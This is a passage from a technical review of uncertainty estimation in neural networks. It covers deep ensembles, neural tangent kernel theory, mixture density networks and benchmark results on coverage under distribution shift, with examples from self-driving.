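The three examples explain what can produce disagreement, but a trained network is neither a line nor a fixed set of three slopes. The closest link between the linear model and a real network comes from the theory of very wide ones. As a network's hidden layers become wider, training changes each weight less and less, and in the limit the output is effectively linear in the weights. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use this limit to derive what an ensemble predicts. After long training on squared error, a member that began as the random function f₀ predicts

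f(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (f₀(X) − Y)

where X and Y are the training inputs and outcomes. The function Θ, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a weight update made for one input changes the output at another. The term after the minus sign is a correction that carries the member's starting errors on the training data over to the new input.

On a training input, the correction removes the starting error completely, so all members predict the training outcome. If Θ is zero between an input and every training example, there is no correction, and each member keeps its untrained output. Most inputs lie between these cases. If there is one training example and the covariance of the starting functions is proportional to Θ, the disagreement on an input is (1 − r²) times its value before training, where r is the similarity between the two inputs under Θ, scaled so that every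 input has a similarity of 1 with itself. A similarity of 0.9 leaves 19% of the starting disagreement, and 0.5 leaves 75%.

The linear model in the previous example satisfies the assumption about covariance, so its disagreement is a Bayesian posterior variance for noise-free data. Standard networks don't satisfy it, because the variance of their random starting functions lacks a component corresponding to the training of the earlier layers. He and colleagues add this component by giving each member a fixed random function that training cannot change. They prove that, for infinitely wide networks and infinitely many members, the modified ensemble's variance is at least as large as a standard ensemble's at every input. The standard ensemble's variance is in turn at least as large as that of an ensemble whose members train only their last layer.

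He and colleagues tested this on 20 points from the curve y = x sin(x), in two clusters, using networks with two hidden layers of 512 units each. The standard ensemble was overconfident away from the clusters, while the modified one closely matched the theoretical posterior. They then trained on the first 700,000 records of a 2008 flight-delay dataset and tested on later records. The modified ensemble had a slightly worse negative log-likelihood than the standard one under little shift, but did better as the shift increased. In image classification, the modified ensemble was much less confident than the standard one when networks trained on handwritten digits received letters, but showed no clear advantage when networks trained on photographs of objects received house numbers.

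For classification, He and colleagues had to choose a scale for the random functions that matched the training targets, and found that this choice could trade performance on familiar inputs against performance on unfamiliar ones. Choosing s² in the linear model poses the same problem. The size of the disagreement reflects an assumption made before training, and we can tell only from data whether that assumption suits the task.

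The theory also does not cover feature learning, as He and colleagues acknowledge. In the infinite-width limit, the hidden layers barely change during training, so the similarity between two inputs is fixed from the start. But networks of practical width learn which features to keep, so representation collapse can occur in every ensemble member, and all of them may then agree on an unfamiliar input.

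### Do real networks learn different functions?

Ordinary networks learn different functions when they start from different random weights, at least in image classification. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained several types of network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Networks from different starts reached similar accuracy, but their weight vectors were almost perpendicular and they assigned different labels to many of the same images. Versions of one network saved during a single training run were much more alike.

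They also compared the variety from separate starts with the variety from methods that save computation by producing several networks from one run, such as adding random changes to the trained weights. The test images came from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that was not used to train any of the networks. For each method, they measured variety across five networks using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each network's class probabilities with the average and is zero if all five networks give the same probabilities.

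| Source of the five networks | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Versions saved during one run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian sampling along five main directions of one run | 0.087 |
| Gaussian sampling of each weight separately | 0.034 |

Networks trained from different starting weights diverged about two and a half times as much as those produced by the next best method. The gap was wider on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images than on clean ones. Fort and colleagues argue that this diversity among networks explains why ensembles are less overconfident under shift, since averaging nearly identical predictions barely changes their confidence.

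When Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the data order separately, both made the networks differ, but the starting weights had the larger effect. On one type of processor, even runs with the same starting weights and data order ended with slightly different predictions because of small differences in the computation. They also tested a training method that repeatedly raises the learning rate so that a single network moves on to new solutions. The solutions from one run were significantly less varied than networks trained from separate starting weights, which again suggests that a shared start limits variety.

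The members of an ensemble share many of their mistakes. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images, with unrelated errors spread evenly over ten classes, would choose different labels on about 19% of images. Fort and colleagues found that networks trained from different starting points disagreed less often than this theoretical limit. The networks have the same design and training data, so it is not surprising that they misclassify many of the same images.

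A safety system needs more than a measure of how much networks differ, because networks can agree on an unfamiliar input that resembles their training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then tested it on letters. All of the letters belonged to unknown classes, but the networks agreed most on "I", which looks like the digit 1, and disagreed more about letters that looked different from any digit.

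### Adding variety with random functions

If random starts don't provide enough variety, an engineer can add more. Osband and colleagues give each member two networks and add their outputs. One network, called the prior function, has random weights that never change. The other is trained so that the sum fits the data. Where there are data, the trained network cancels the prior function and the members agree. Elsewhere, training doesn't force this cancellation, and each member's own prior function continues to affect its prediction.

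Resampling the training data can fail to make an ensemble's networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs. If a robot learning by trial and error has never received a reward, every outcome in its data is zero, and so is every outcome in any resampled dataset. The whole ensemble may then learn to predict zero for every situation, including those the robot has never tried. Similarly, if every pedestrian in a training set stopped at the kerb, every pedestrian in a resampled set would too, and resampling could not produce a network that predicts otherwise.

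Osband and colleagues tested this in a simulated task on a grid of N rows, where only one sequence of N moves earns a reward and each correct move gives a small negative reward. The number of attempts that random exploration needs grows at least as fast as 2ᴺ. They gave three ensembles, each of 20 networks, up to 500,000 attempts on grids of up to 60 rows. The ensemble that used only resampling did better than random exploration but failed on large grids, and adding a penalty that pulled the weights towards their starting values helped little. Only the ensemble with prior functions solved the large grids, and the time it needed grew roughly as N³. It was also the only method that learned a second task, swinging up and balancing a pole on a moving cart.

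All three ensembles had random starting weights, so in these tasks random starts and resampling together did not produce enough disagreement about untried situations. But exploration needs at least one member to overestimate the value of something new, so that the robot tries it, whereas a driving system needs its intervals to contain the pedestrian's path. Osband and colleagues did not test intervals, and they too had to choose a scale for their random functions, and that scale affected the results.

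### Which sources of variance does an ensemble capture?

The line and the three-weight model each had a different source of disagreement, and a real network has both. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) calls them data variability, which comes from the particular sample of training data, and procedural variability, which comes from random choices during training. A deep ensemble trains every member on the same data, so it captures only procedural variability and misses whatever disagreement different training data would add.

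*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) measured both parts on four classification tasks. It used mutual information instead of the variance of the means because classifiers output probabilities. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction (a measure of how spread out its probabilities are) minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. If one member gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average is even and the mutual information is about 0.37. If both members give even odds, the average is again even, but the mutual information is zero because their predictions are identical.

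For the CIFAR-10 photographs, they made ten versions of the training set by giving the examples random weights, so that none were left out. They then trained ten networks with different seeds on each version, 100 in all. Differences among networks trained on the same version measured the effect of seeds, and differences between the averages for each version measured the effect of resampling. Finally, they compared the effect of seeds with the disagreement in an ordinary deep ensemble trained on the original data.

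| Task | Resampling relative to seeds | Ordinary ensemble relative to seeds | Rank correlation of ensemble and seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Changing the random seed had about two to five times as much effect on disagreement as resampling the training data. On this evidence, an ordinary ensemble, which varies only the seeds, captures most of the total effect. This also explains why Lakshminarayanan and colleagues lost little by giving up resampling.

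Jain and Bates also prove that the sum of both parts approaches the Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty as data grows. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true relationship and that the data determine its weights, and they concede that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. More importantly for distribution shift, their experiments used ordinary test sets. In the simple models, all of the line's uncertainty came from resampling and all of the uncertainty at the input (1, 1, 3) came from random starts, so the ratio of the two parts can change completely with the input. In the skin lesion and news tasks, every member also started from the same pretrained network, so neither part includes the variation that different pretraining would have caused.

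Jain and Bates suggest, based on their results, that practitioners who want to reduce uncertainty may gain more from a larger ensemble than from more data. That is reasonable for familiar inputs, where averaging over more seeds removes random variation from the prediction. A larger ensemble does not help when a self-driving car encounters a person pushing a bicycle and its networks were trained without any such examples. A hundred networks would give a more precise estimate of the disagreement than five, but they would still need those examples to learn to predict where the person will go.

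Adding the two parts together still leaves out errors that all members share. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrate this with a deep ensemble trained on an artificial curve. The curve completes more than seven cycles between x = 0 and x = 0.4, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy at larger x. The training method discouraged complicated functions, so the networks all missed the rapid cycles in the same way and disagreed little where they were most wrong. Their variance heads did predict higher variance there, but this counted the errors as noise in the data.

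A planner that used the total variance would have been partly protected in that case, but only because the errors occurred on training inputs. On an unfamiliar input, the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way, as three ReLU networks with nearly equal slopes would if the true function curved. Both terms of the total variance can then be small while the error is large.

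## Does the spread inside a mixture density network signal unfamiliar inputs?

Component spread, the weighted variance of the component means in a mixture density network, can rise on unfamiliar inputs. It also rises on familiar inputs that have several right answers, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, so a high value alone does not show that an input is unfamiliar. As with the output of a variance head, training does not constrain component spread away from the training data.

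### One network with several answers

*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) introduced the design. A network trained on squared error learns the average outcome for each input, and that average can be wrong even if every outcome in the data is right. Suppose half the drivers in the training data pass an obstacle 1 metre to the left of its centre and half pass 1 metre to the right. The average path runs into the obstacle. One of Bishop's demonstrations was robot inverse kinematics, the task of finding joint angles that put a robot's hand at a chosen point. An arm can often reach the same point with its elbow bent either way, but the average of the two sets of angles may miss it.

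A mixture density network predicts several answers at once. It is a single network whose last layer outputs a weight πₖ, a mean μₖ and a variance vₖ for each of K Gaussian components. A softmax function turns raw outputs aₖ into positive weights that sum to one:

πₖ = exp(aₖ) / Σ exp(aⱼ)

The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the whole mixture,

−log Σ πₖ N(y; μₖ, vₖ)

where N(y; μₖ, vₖ) is the density that component k gives to the outcome y. Suppose the drivers' positions vary around each of the two paths with a variance of 0.04. Two components with means of −1 and 1, equal weights and variances of 0.04 then have an expected loss of about 0.50. The best single Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.04, and its expected loss is 1.44.

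Training divides the examples among the components. The gradient for one component's mean is

rₖ (μₖ − y) / vₖ, with rₖ = πₖ N(y; μₖ, vₖ) / Σ πⱼ N(y; μⱼ, vⱼ)

This is the gradient for a single Gaussian network multiplied by rₖ, the component's share of the example. Early in training, the two means might be −0.2 and 0.2, with equal weights and variances of 0.25. An outcome of 1 then gives the right-hand component a share of 0.83 and the left-hand one 0.17. For an outcome of −1, the shares are reversed. Each component therefore moves towards the side it already fits better, until each covers one side.

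### Joint and separate training

An ensemble of Gaussian networks also produces a mixture, and the same total-variance formula applies to it. But a mixture density network trains its components jointly, which lets them specialise. Each member of a deep ensemble trains separately on all the data, so it has to account for both groups of drivers by itself.

| Model | Predicted means | Average predicted variance | Variance of the means |
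|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture density network, two components | −1 and 1 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Ensemble of two Gaussian networks | 0 and 0 | 1.04 | 0 |

The total variance is 1.04 in both rows, but the two models divide it in opposite ways. The mixture density network describes the drivers' behavior better because its components lie where the cars go, while the ensemble gives the better warning signal because its members agree, as they should in a familiar scene.

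El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2023) observed this difference in *Deep Gaussian Mixture Ensembles*. They drew 800 points with inputs between −4 and 4. About 70% of the outcomes followed the curve x³ and the rest followed −x³, all with added noise. A mixture density network with two components fit both curves. A deep ensemble with two members missed both, and each member predicted too large a variance.

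### Component spread as a measure of ignorance

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling*, proposed using the two parts of the variance inside one mixture density network as separate warnings. They interpret the average component variance, Σ πₖvₖ, as aleatoric uncertainty. They interpret component spread, which they call explained variance, as epistemic uncertainty:

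component spread = Σ πₖ (μₖ − μ̄)², where μ̄ = Σ πₖμₖ

They reason that a Gaussian network's predicted variance captures noise in the data, so the rest of the total variance must correspond to ignorance. The method is attractive because it is fast. Computing both terms took 48 milliseconds, compared with 1,209 milliseconds for a method that ran a network 50 times with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network on each run.

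They tested the idea on a wavy surface over two input coordinates, each between −6 and 6, using a network with ten components. In one test, they removed all training data from a quarter of the input space. In another, they added uniform noise between −2 and 2 to the outcomes in that quarter. The third used training outcomes from two functions, the surface and its mirror image, so most inputs had two right answers.

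| Case | Average component variance | Component spread |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | High | High |
| Heavy noise | High | High in some places, low in others |
| Two functions | Low | High |

The missing-data result supports the method. Component spread and average component variance both rose in the empty quarter. Spread marked it more clearly, and the dropout method hardly detected it. However, the result depended on weight decay. With more decay, the empty quarter stood out more, mainly because the average component variance changed. Choi and colleagues showed all of this on plots, without scores, and did not test an ensemble.

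The third case contradicts the view that spread measures ignorance. With two functions, the network had plenty of data everywhere and fitted both answers accurately, yet the spread was high wherever the two were far apart. Choi and colleagues describe a driver who could reasonably steer left or right around a car as a case of high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, but their own measure classifies it the other way round.

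They argue that the two terms together can distinguish all three cases. A low average component variance identifies the two-function case, but in the noisy quarter both terms were high in places, as they were where data were missing. One likely reason is the shape of the noise. Uniform noise between −2 and 2 has a variance of 1.33, and ten narrow components spaced evenly across that range have a spread of 1.32, so a mixture can represent almost all of the noise as spread.

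### The highway simulation

Choi and colleagues then used component spread to decide when a simulated car should switch controllers. They trained networks on automatically generated demonstrations of aggressive driving, leaving out any that ended in a collision. Each network predicted a heading from six distances to nearby cars and the car's offset from its lane. They tested the simulated car in recorded traffic from US Highway 101. Whenever the log of the spread exceeded −2, a cautious rule-based controller took over and kept the car in its lane. They counted both hitting another car and leaving the road as collisions.

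| Controller | Collisions, all cars | Collisions, 70% of cars | Lane changes per run, all cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten components, switching on component spread | 0% | 0% | 1.62 |
| Ten components, switching on average component variance | 0% | 1.16% | 0.09 |
| Ten components alone | 7.55% | 3.49% | 1.67 |
| One component alone | 15.09% | 25.58% | 1.38 |
| Plain regression | 28.30% | 41.86% | 2.05 |
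| Rule-based controller alone | 0% | 1.16% | 0 |

The percentages correspond to whole numbers of collisions if there were 53 runs with all the cars and 86 with fewer. On that assumption, plain regression had 15 collisions in the first set of runs and 36 in the second, while the ten-component network without switching had 4 and 3. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a network that could represent several manoeuvres.

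The last few collisions disappeared with switching. If switching had made no difference, the network without it would have had all four collisions in the first set about 6% of the time, and all three in the second set about 12% of the time. Both together would happen less than 1% of the time, so switching probably helped. It is less clear that component spread was responsible, because the rule-based controller almost never collided on its own, and handing over to it often enough would have prevented collisions whatever the signal measured.

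Switching on average component variance was nearly as safe, with one collision in 139 runs by the same calculation. Switching on component spread was more efficient. With all the cars present, the car finished in an average of 15.8 seconds with 1.62 lane changes when component spread was the signal, compared with 17.5 seconds and 0.09 lane changes when average component variance was. The average component variance seems to have triggered the cautious controller for much of the drive. A higher threshold might have corrected this, but Choi and colleagues report only one version of each method.

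The threshold for component spread was tuned by hand, because the variance has no natural scale. The car that used component spread also switched to the rule-based controller when the car ahead came within 1.5 metres, while the other methods switched at 2.5 metres. The shorter distance probably did not lower its collision rate, since a distance of 1 metre led to more collisions than 2.5 metres, but switching later may have helped it finish sooner.

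The comparison also lacked two controllers that would have tested the central claim. A one-component network that switched control based on its predicted variance would have shown whether a useful warning requires a mixture, and an ensemble would have shown whether disagreement warns better than spread. The test did not label any scenes as unfamiliar, so we cannot tell from the collision rates whether high spread marked gaps in the training data or scenes where the car could pass on either side.

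### Why the loss does not force components apart

As with a variance head, the loss has no term for unfamiliar inputs, so training does nothing to separate the components on them. Even on familiar inputs with one right answer, all ten components can share the same mean, or one can have nearly all the weight while the other nine means lie anywhere. Both arrangements fit the data almost equally well, but they can produce very different spreads on a new input.

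This also suggests why the spread rose in Choi and colleagues' empty quarter. Different components may have fitted different parts of the wavy surface, so their means would have differed if several of them shared the weight where there were no data. Whether they shared it depends on how the network happened to extend its weights into the gap, so another surface or training method could give a different result.

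The weights matter because they can hide a difference between the means. For two components with weights π and 1 − π,

component spread = π (1 − π) (μ₁ − μ₂)²

Suppose a ReLU network outputs a mixture of two components whose means rise with slopes of 0.8 and 1.2 along a line away from the data. The raw outputs for the mixture weights are also affine there, so let their difference grow by 0.5 per unit of distance.

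| Distance | Larger weight | Component spread | Variance of the same means with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.924 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.11 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.003 | 16 |

The means move apart steadily, but the softmax soon gives one component almost all the weight, and the spread falls towards zero. A deep ensemble weights its members equally at every input, so its disagreement keeps growing. The mixture's spread would grow too if the two raw weight outputs had the same slope, but training does not determine those slopes outside the data. With the tanh units that Choi and colleagues used, both the spread and a variance head's output would level off far from the data.

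The components also share their hidden layers, so representation collapse in that one network is enough to keep the spread at the level it has on familiar inputs. For the same to happen in an ensemble, every network would have to independently discard the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Even on familiar data, the components may not separate as intended. *Probabilistic Regression via Neural Network Ensembles* (Winheim, Amirkhanian and colleagues, 2026) lists mode collapse as a practical problem in training mixture density networks. In mode collapse, the mixture loses some of the possible outcomes, so it may cover only one side of the obstacle. A low spread therefore does not prove that only one outcome is possible.

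### Ensembles of mixture predictors

An engineer can combine the two methods by training several mixture predictors separately. Each can represent both ways round the obstacle, and differences between the predictors can show a lack of knowledge. But the variance of their means is a poor measure of those differences. The table gives three examples of two-member ensembles. Each listed position is a narrow mixture component, and a member with two positions weights them equally.

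| Member A predicts (m) | Member B predicts (m) | Variance of the members' means | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | −1 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| −1 or 1 | −3 or 3 | 0 | 0.69 |

In the last row, the two members disagree completely about how much room the car will leave, but both of their predictions have a mean of zero, so the variance of the means is zero too. Mutual information, which Jain and Bates used for classifiers, detects this disagreement because it compares whole distributions and is zero only when the members predict the same one.

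Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Based Uncertainty Modeling for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, applied this measure to vehicle paths. The entropy of a Gaussian mixture has no exact formula, so they estimate it by sampling:

1. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the final positions that each predictor gives for a vehicle.
2. Draw samples from each mixture and average the negative log of their density under that same mixture. The average over the predictors is the aleatoric part.
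3. Pool the samples and average the negative log of their density under the combined mixture. This is the total uncertainty.
4. Subtract the aleatoric part from the total. The difference is the mutual information, which they interpret as epistemic uncertainty.

With only one predictor, there is no disagreement to measure, so this method counts all of the predictor's entropy as aleatoric, however far apart its components are. Choi and colleagues would call part of the uncertainty in the same prediction epistemic. The two-function case supports Distelzweig and colleagues, although their approach gives no epistemic signal for a single network.

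Distelzweig and colleagues tested ensembles of three predictors on nuScenes, a dataset of real driving scenes. One ensemble combined predictors of different designs. Its total uncertainty had a correlation of 0.38 with prediction error, measured as the average distance between the true path and the closest of five proposed paths. When each of these predictors was used alone, the correlations were 0.15, 0.26 and 0.27. Even 0.38 is weak, since a linear relationship of that strength accounts for only about 14% of the variation in error.

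They then altered the inputs to imitate faults in a car's perception. They reversed or shuffled a vehicle's past positions, blanked half of the recorded past for all vehicles, deleted three quarters of the lanes, or combined some of these changes. In most altered datasets, the median mutual information was above the upper quartile for the original scenes. The exception was blanking, where it exceeded only the original median. The aleatoric part also rose, but mutual information separated altered scenes from original ones most clearly.

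Detecting an altered scene was easier than judging the size of the error in it. Across the altered datasets, the mixed ensemble's correlation between total uncertainty and error ranged from 0.24 to 0.38, never higher than on the original scenes. The test used corrupted inputs, which may differ from unfamiliar roads or road users. Because the mixed ensemble contained three designs, its mutual information reflected differences between those designs as well as separate training.

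### Separate networks trained together

Unlike the members of an ensemble, the components of a mixture density network share hidden layers and train under one loss. El-Laham and colleagues' method gives each component its own network but still divides the examples among the networks. Training alternates between computing each network's share of every example, as in the formula for rₖ, and training each network on the examples weighted by those shares.

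Using separate networks did not guarantee enough uncertainty outside the range of the training data. El-Laham and colleagues jointly trained five networks on noisy samples of x³ for x between −4 and 4. The uncertainty matched the data inside that range but was too small for inputs between −5 and −4 or between 4 and 5. The negative log-likelihood was 2.55 on the training data and 7.50 on the test data outside the range. Adding 10% dropout reduced the test figure to 4.30 and raised the training figure only to 2.63. The paper doesn't report results for an ordinary deep ensemble without dropout on the same test, so joint training may not have caused the shortfall.

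El-Laham and colleagues say that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty cannot be separated in a mixture density network, and they list no epistemic term for Bishop's original design. They also compared mixture density networks with deep ensembles on unfamiliar images, after adapting the mixture to output class probabilities. They trained both on handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of clothing, where the average entropy was 0.66 for the mixture density network and 0.71 for the ensemble. However, both used dropout, and the score averaged the entropy of individual predictions, which leaves out the differences between components. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence about component spread.

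Winheim and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison by training three models on a noisy sine curve with no data between x = 0.25 and x = 0.75. One was a deep ensemble of five networks. Another, DENSE, trained five networks jointly so that their combined predictions matched the distribution of the data. The third, LipNet, was a single network with five output points, whose spread represented its whole uncertainty. Uncertainty rose in the gap for the deep ensemble and DENSE, but not for LipNet. With the full data, LipNet and DENSE had the same average negative log-likelihood of −1.33, so this difference could not be predicted from their scores on familiar data.

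DENSE trained its networks jointly and still became more uncertain, so having separate networks may matter more than training them separately. But El-Laham and colleagues' jointly trained networks fell short beyond the edge of their data, and both results come from small artificial problems. LipNet is also an imperfect stand-in for a mixture density network. It outputs points instead of Gaussians and trains with a different loss. It also has layers that limit how quickly its outputs can change, which might have kept the five points together in the gap.

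None of these studies measured component spread and ensemble disagreement on the same shifted data. A direct test would need both unfamiliar scenes and familiar scenes with two right answers. Otherwise, a mixture density network could score well even if its spread did not distinguish between them.

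## How much better are ensembles on shifted data, and where do they fail?

On shifted data, ensembles are usually more accurate and less overconfident than single networks, but their intervals still miss the truth too often. In tests on six sets of real images, ensembles of five networks closed only about a fifth of the gap between a single network's coverage and the 90% target. All the members share part of the remaining error, so their disagreement doesn't reflect it. The main comparisons leave out mixture density networks, so they are mostly between ensembles and single networks that predict one outcome.

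### Damaged images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on copies with 16 types of damage, such as blur and noise, each at five intensities. They compared an ensemble of ten networks with a single network, dropout, and temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw outputs by one constant so that its predicted probabilities match its accuracy on held-out data.

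The table shows calibration error instead of coverage because a classifier doesn't output an interval. Calibration error is computed by grouping predictions by their stated probability, comparing the average probability in each group with the share of correct labels, and averaging the gaps. If a network gives its labels a probability of 90% and 70% of them are correct, the gap is 0.20. The table gives the median and upper quartile of this error over the 80 damaged versions of each test set.

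| Method | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

On ImageNet, the ensemble's calibration error was about a third of the single network's. On CIFAR-10, dropout had a slightly lower median error than the ensemble, which did better only in the harder cases. Temperature scaling worked well under mild damage but much less well under heavy damage, because its constant came from clean images. The ensemble also got worse as the damage increased. Its upper-quartile error on CIFAR-10 was three times its median error, and Ovadia and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew, whatever the method.

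An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one network, but this may not explain its lead. Doubling the number of filters in the single network did not improve its calibration under medium or heavy damage. Most of the benefit came from the first five members, although larger ensembles, of up to 50, did somewhat better.

The ensemble's lead was smaller on other kinds of data. In a task of predicting clicks on advertisements, where shift was simulated by replacing some categorical features with random values, the ensemble's median calibration error was 0.100, no better than the single network's 0.097. Its Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) was better, at 0.366 against 0.385, but dropout overtook it once the chance of replacing a feature exceeded 60%. On rotated and translated images of handwritten digits, the best method was a Bayesian network that learns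 a distribution for each weight, but this method proved hard to train on larger problems.

Even the best method could be far from safe, as a test on bacterial DNA showed. Classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria were given sequences from those classes mixed with sequences from 60 others. The ensemble again did best, but fewer than 65% of its predictions were right when it gave them a probability of at least 90%.

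### Coverage when the outcome is a number

A planner needs regions for positions, so regression results are more relevant to planning than classification results. Gustafsson and colleagues built a benchmark of 12 regression datasets, where the task is to predict one number from a small image. Two datasets had no shift and served as a baseline. Four had an artificial shift, and six contained real images with shifts such as a change of country or hospital. Each ensemble had five networks with variance heads, and the target coverage for the intervals was 90%.

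Before each test, they adjusted the intervals on held-out images from the training distribution:

1. For each held-out image, measure how far the true outcome lies outside the interval. An outcome 3 units beyond an end scores 3, and one that lies 2 units inside the nearer end scores −2.
2. Find the score that 90% of these images do not exceed.
3. Move both ends of every interval outwards by that amount, or inwards if it is negative.

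Every method therefore had exactly 90% coverage on held-out familiar images, and any drop in coverage on the test images came mainly from the shift. Without a shift, coverage stayed between 90% and 91% for both the single network and the ensemble. The results for the other ten datasets follow.

| Task and shift | Coverage, single network | Coverage, ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Cell count, beyond the training range | 54% | 59% |
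| Cell count, in a gap in the training range | 66% | 71% |
| Chair angle, beyond the training range | 62% | 62% |
| Chair angle, in a gap in the training range | 69% | 73% |
| Wealth from satellite images, other African countries | 84% | 87% |
| Heart volume, another phase of the heartbeat | 73% | 80% |
| Brain tumour size, other scans | 87% | 87% |
| Skin lesion size, Austria to Australia | 80% | 82% |
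| Area of cell nuclei, other hospitals | 59% | 55% |
| Area of buildings, US cities to rural Austria | 70% | 81% |

None of the ten methods in the benchmark reached 90% coverage on any of the six real datasets. Averaged over those six, coverage was 75.6% for the single network and 78.6% for the ensemble. The ensemble's average gain on the four artificial shifts was also about three percentage points. When Gustafsson and colleagues gradually increased the shift in the cell and chair images, coverage fell at each step for all five methods they tried.

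For heart volume, the ensemble's intervals averaged 40 units on familiar images, compared with 52 for the single network, but the ensemble covered more of the outcomes on shifted images. It therefore didn't gain coverage simply by making every interval wider. Either its mean was more accurate on the shifted images or its intervals widened more. For buildings, the ensemble also had shorter intervals on familiar images and much better coverage on shifted ones.

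The overall coverage figures for the artificial datasets understate the failure, because many test images lie inside the training range. Cell counts ran from 50 to 150 in training and from 1 to 200 in testing, so about half the test images were inside the training range if the counts were evenly spread. If the intervals contained the true count for 90% of that half, those images would account for 45 percentage points of the overall coverage. Coverage on the images outside the range would then be only about 27% for the ensemble and 19% for the single network. The same calculation for chairs, with two thirds of the test angles inside the training range, gives about 5% for the ensemble and 7% for the single network.

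The pattern was different for cell nuclei. The ensemble of five networks with variance heads covered 55% of the outcomes, while an ensemble of five without them covered 81%. A single network with intervals of constant width did best, at 84%, even though its intervals on familiar images were shorter than those of the ensemble with variance heads. Gustafsson and colleagues found no clear reason. Judging by the coverage, the predicted variances seem to have fallen on images from the new hospital, as a variance head's output can on unfamiliar inputs, and averaging does not correct this if it happens in all five networks.

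The single network's coverage on this dataset was 59%, but the four-point difference from the ensemble may be due to chance, since repeated runs varied by six points or more. The 11-point gain for buildings is harder to attribute to chance, although those runs varied by about as much.

These results all come from predicting a single number from a small image, but a driving system has to predict a path. The earlier Shifts benchmark (2021) includes a vehicle motion task, but Gustafsson and colleagues point out that its evaluation covered only ensemble-based methods and did not measure calibration, so it cannot show whether these results extend to path prediction.

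### Rejecting the most uncertain inputs

Even if its intervals are too narrow, a system might still use uncertainty to decide when to abstain. Gustafsson and colleagues tested this by setting a threshold that rejected 5% of the held-out familiar images, then measuring coverage on the test images that remained. The single network used predicted variance to reject images, and the ensemble used disagreement.

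| Task | Single network: coverage before and after (images kept) | Ensemble: coverage before and after (images kept) |
|---|---|---|
| Cell count, beyond the range | 54% to 69% (69%) | 59% to 66% (75%) |
| Chair angle, beyond the range | 62% to 65% (92%) | 62% to 75% (77%) |
| Chair angle, in a gap | 69% to 69% (98%) | 73% to 79% (77%) |
| Heart volume | 73% to 75% (69%) | 80% to 76% (69%) |
| Area of buildings | 70% to 73% (71%) | 81% to 84% (57%) |

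Disagreement was the better signal for chairs. The ensemble rejected 23% of the chair test images, compared with about 5% of familiar ones, so many of the rejected images must have come from outside the training range. But the intervals covered almost none of the angles outside that range, so the disagreement was large enough to identify unfamiliar images but far too small to set the width of an interval. For cell counts beyond the training range, predicted variance raised coverage more than disagreement did.

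On the six real datasets, selection by disagreement lowered average coverage by only 0.2 points, while selection by predicted variance raised it by 0.9 points. For heart volume, the ensemble rejected 31% of the images and its coverage fell from 80% to 76%. These figures imply that its intervals contained the true volume for about 87% of the rejected images, and that about four in five of its misses were on images it kept.

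Rejecting images with high disagreement can lower coverage because disagreement also widens the interval, so those images may already have intervals wide enough for their errors. The remaining images include those on which all five networks agreed and were wrong. Coverage is therefore a strict test of disagreement, and the average error on the remaining images might still have fallen. But a planner that relied on disagreement to catch the dangerous cases would have missed most of them here.

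They also tried a signal that rejects an image if its hidden-layer values are unusual compared with those of the training images. For cell counts beyond the range, it raised a single network's coverage from 54% to 89% by rejecting nearly half the images. For heart volume, it rejected 29% of the images and raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. The contrast suggests that artificial tests can make almost any sensible method look better than it would in a hospital.

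### Ensembles that share their weights

Training and running five or ten networks is expensive, and researchers have therefore tried to get similar disagreement from networks that share most of their weights. BatchEnsemble, a method from 2020, gives each layer one shared weight matrix W. Each member k has two short vectors, rₖ and sₖ, and uses the weight

Wᵢⱼ × rₖᵢ × sₖⱼ

between input i and output j of the layer. A layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs has 1,024 weights. Ten separate networks need 10,240 for that layer. BatchEnsemble needs 1,024 shared weights and 64 more for each member, or 1,664 in all, leaving out the constants that each output adds. The members can also run together in a single pass.

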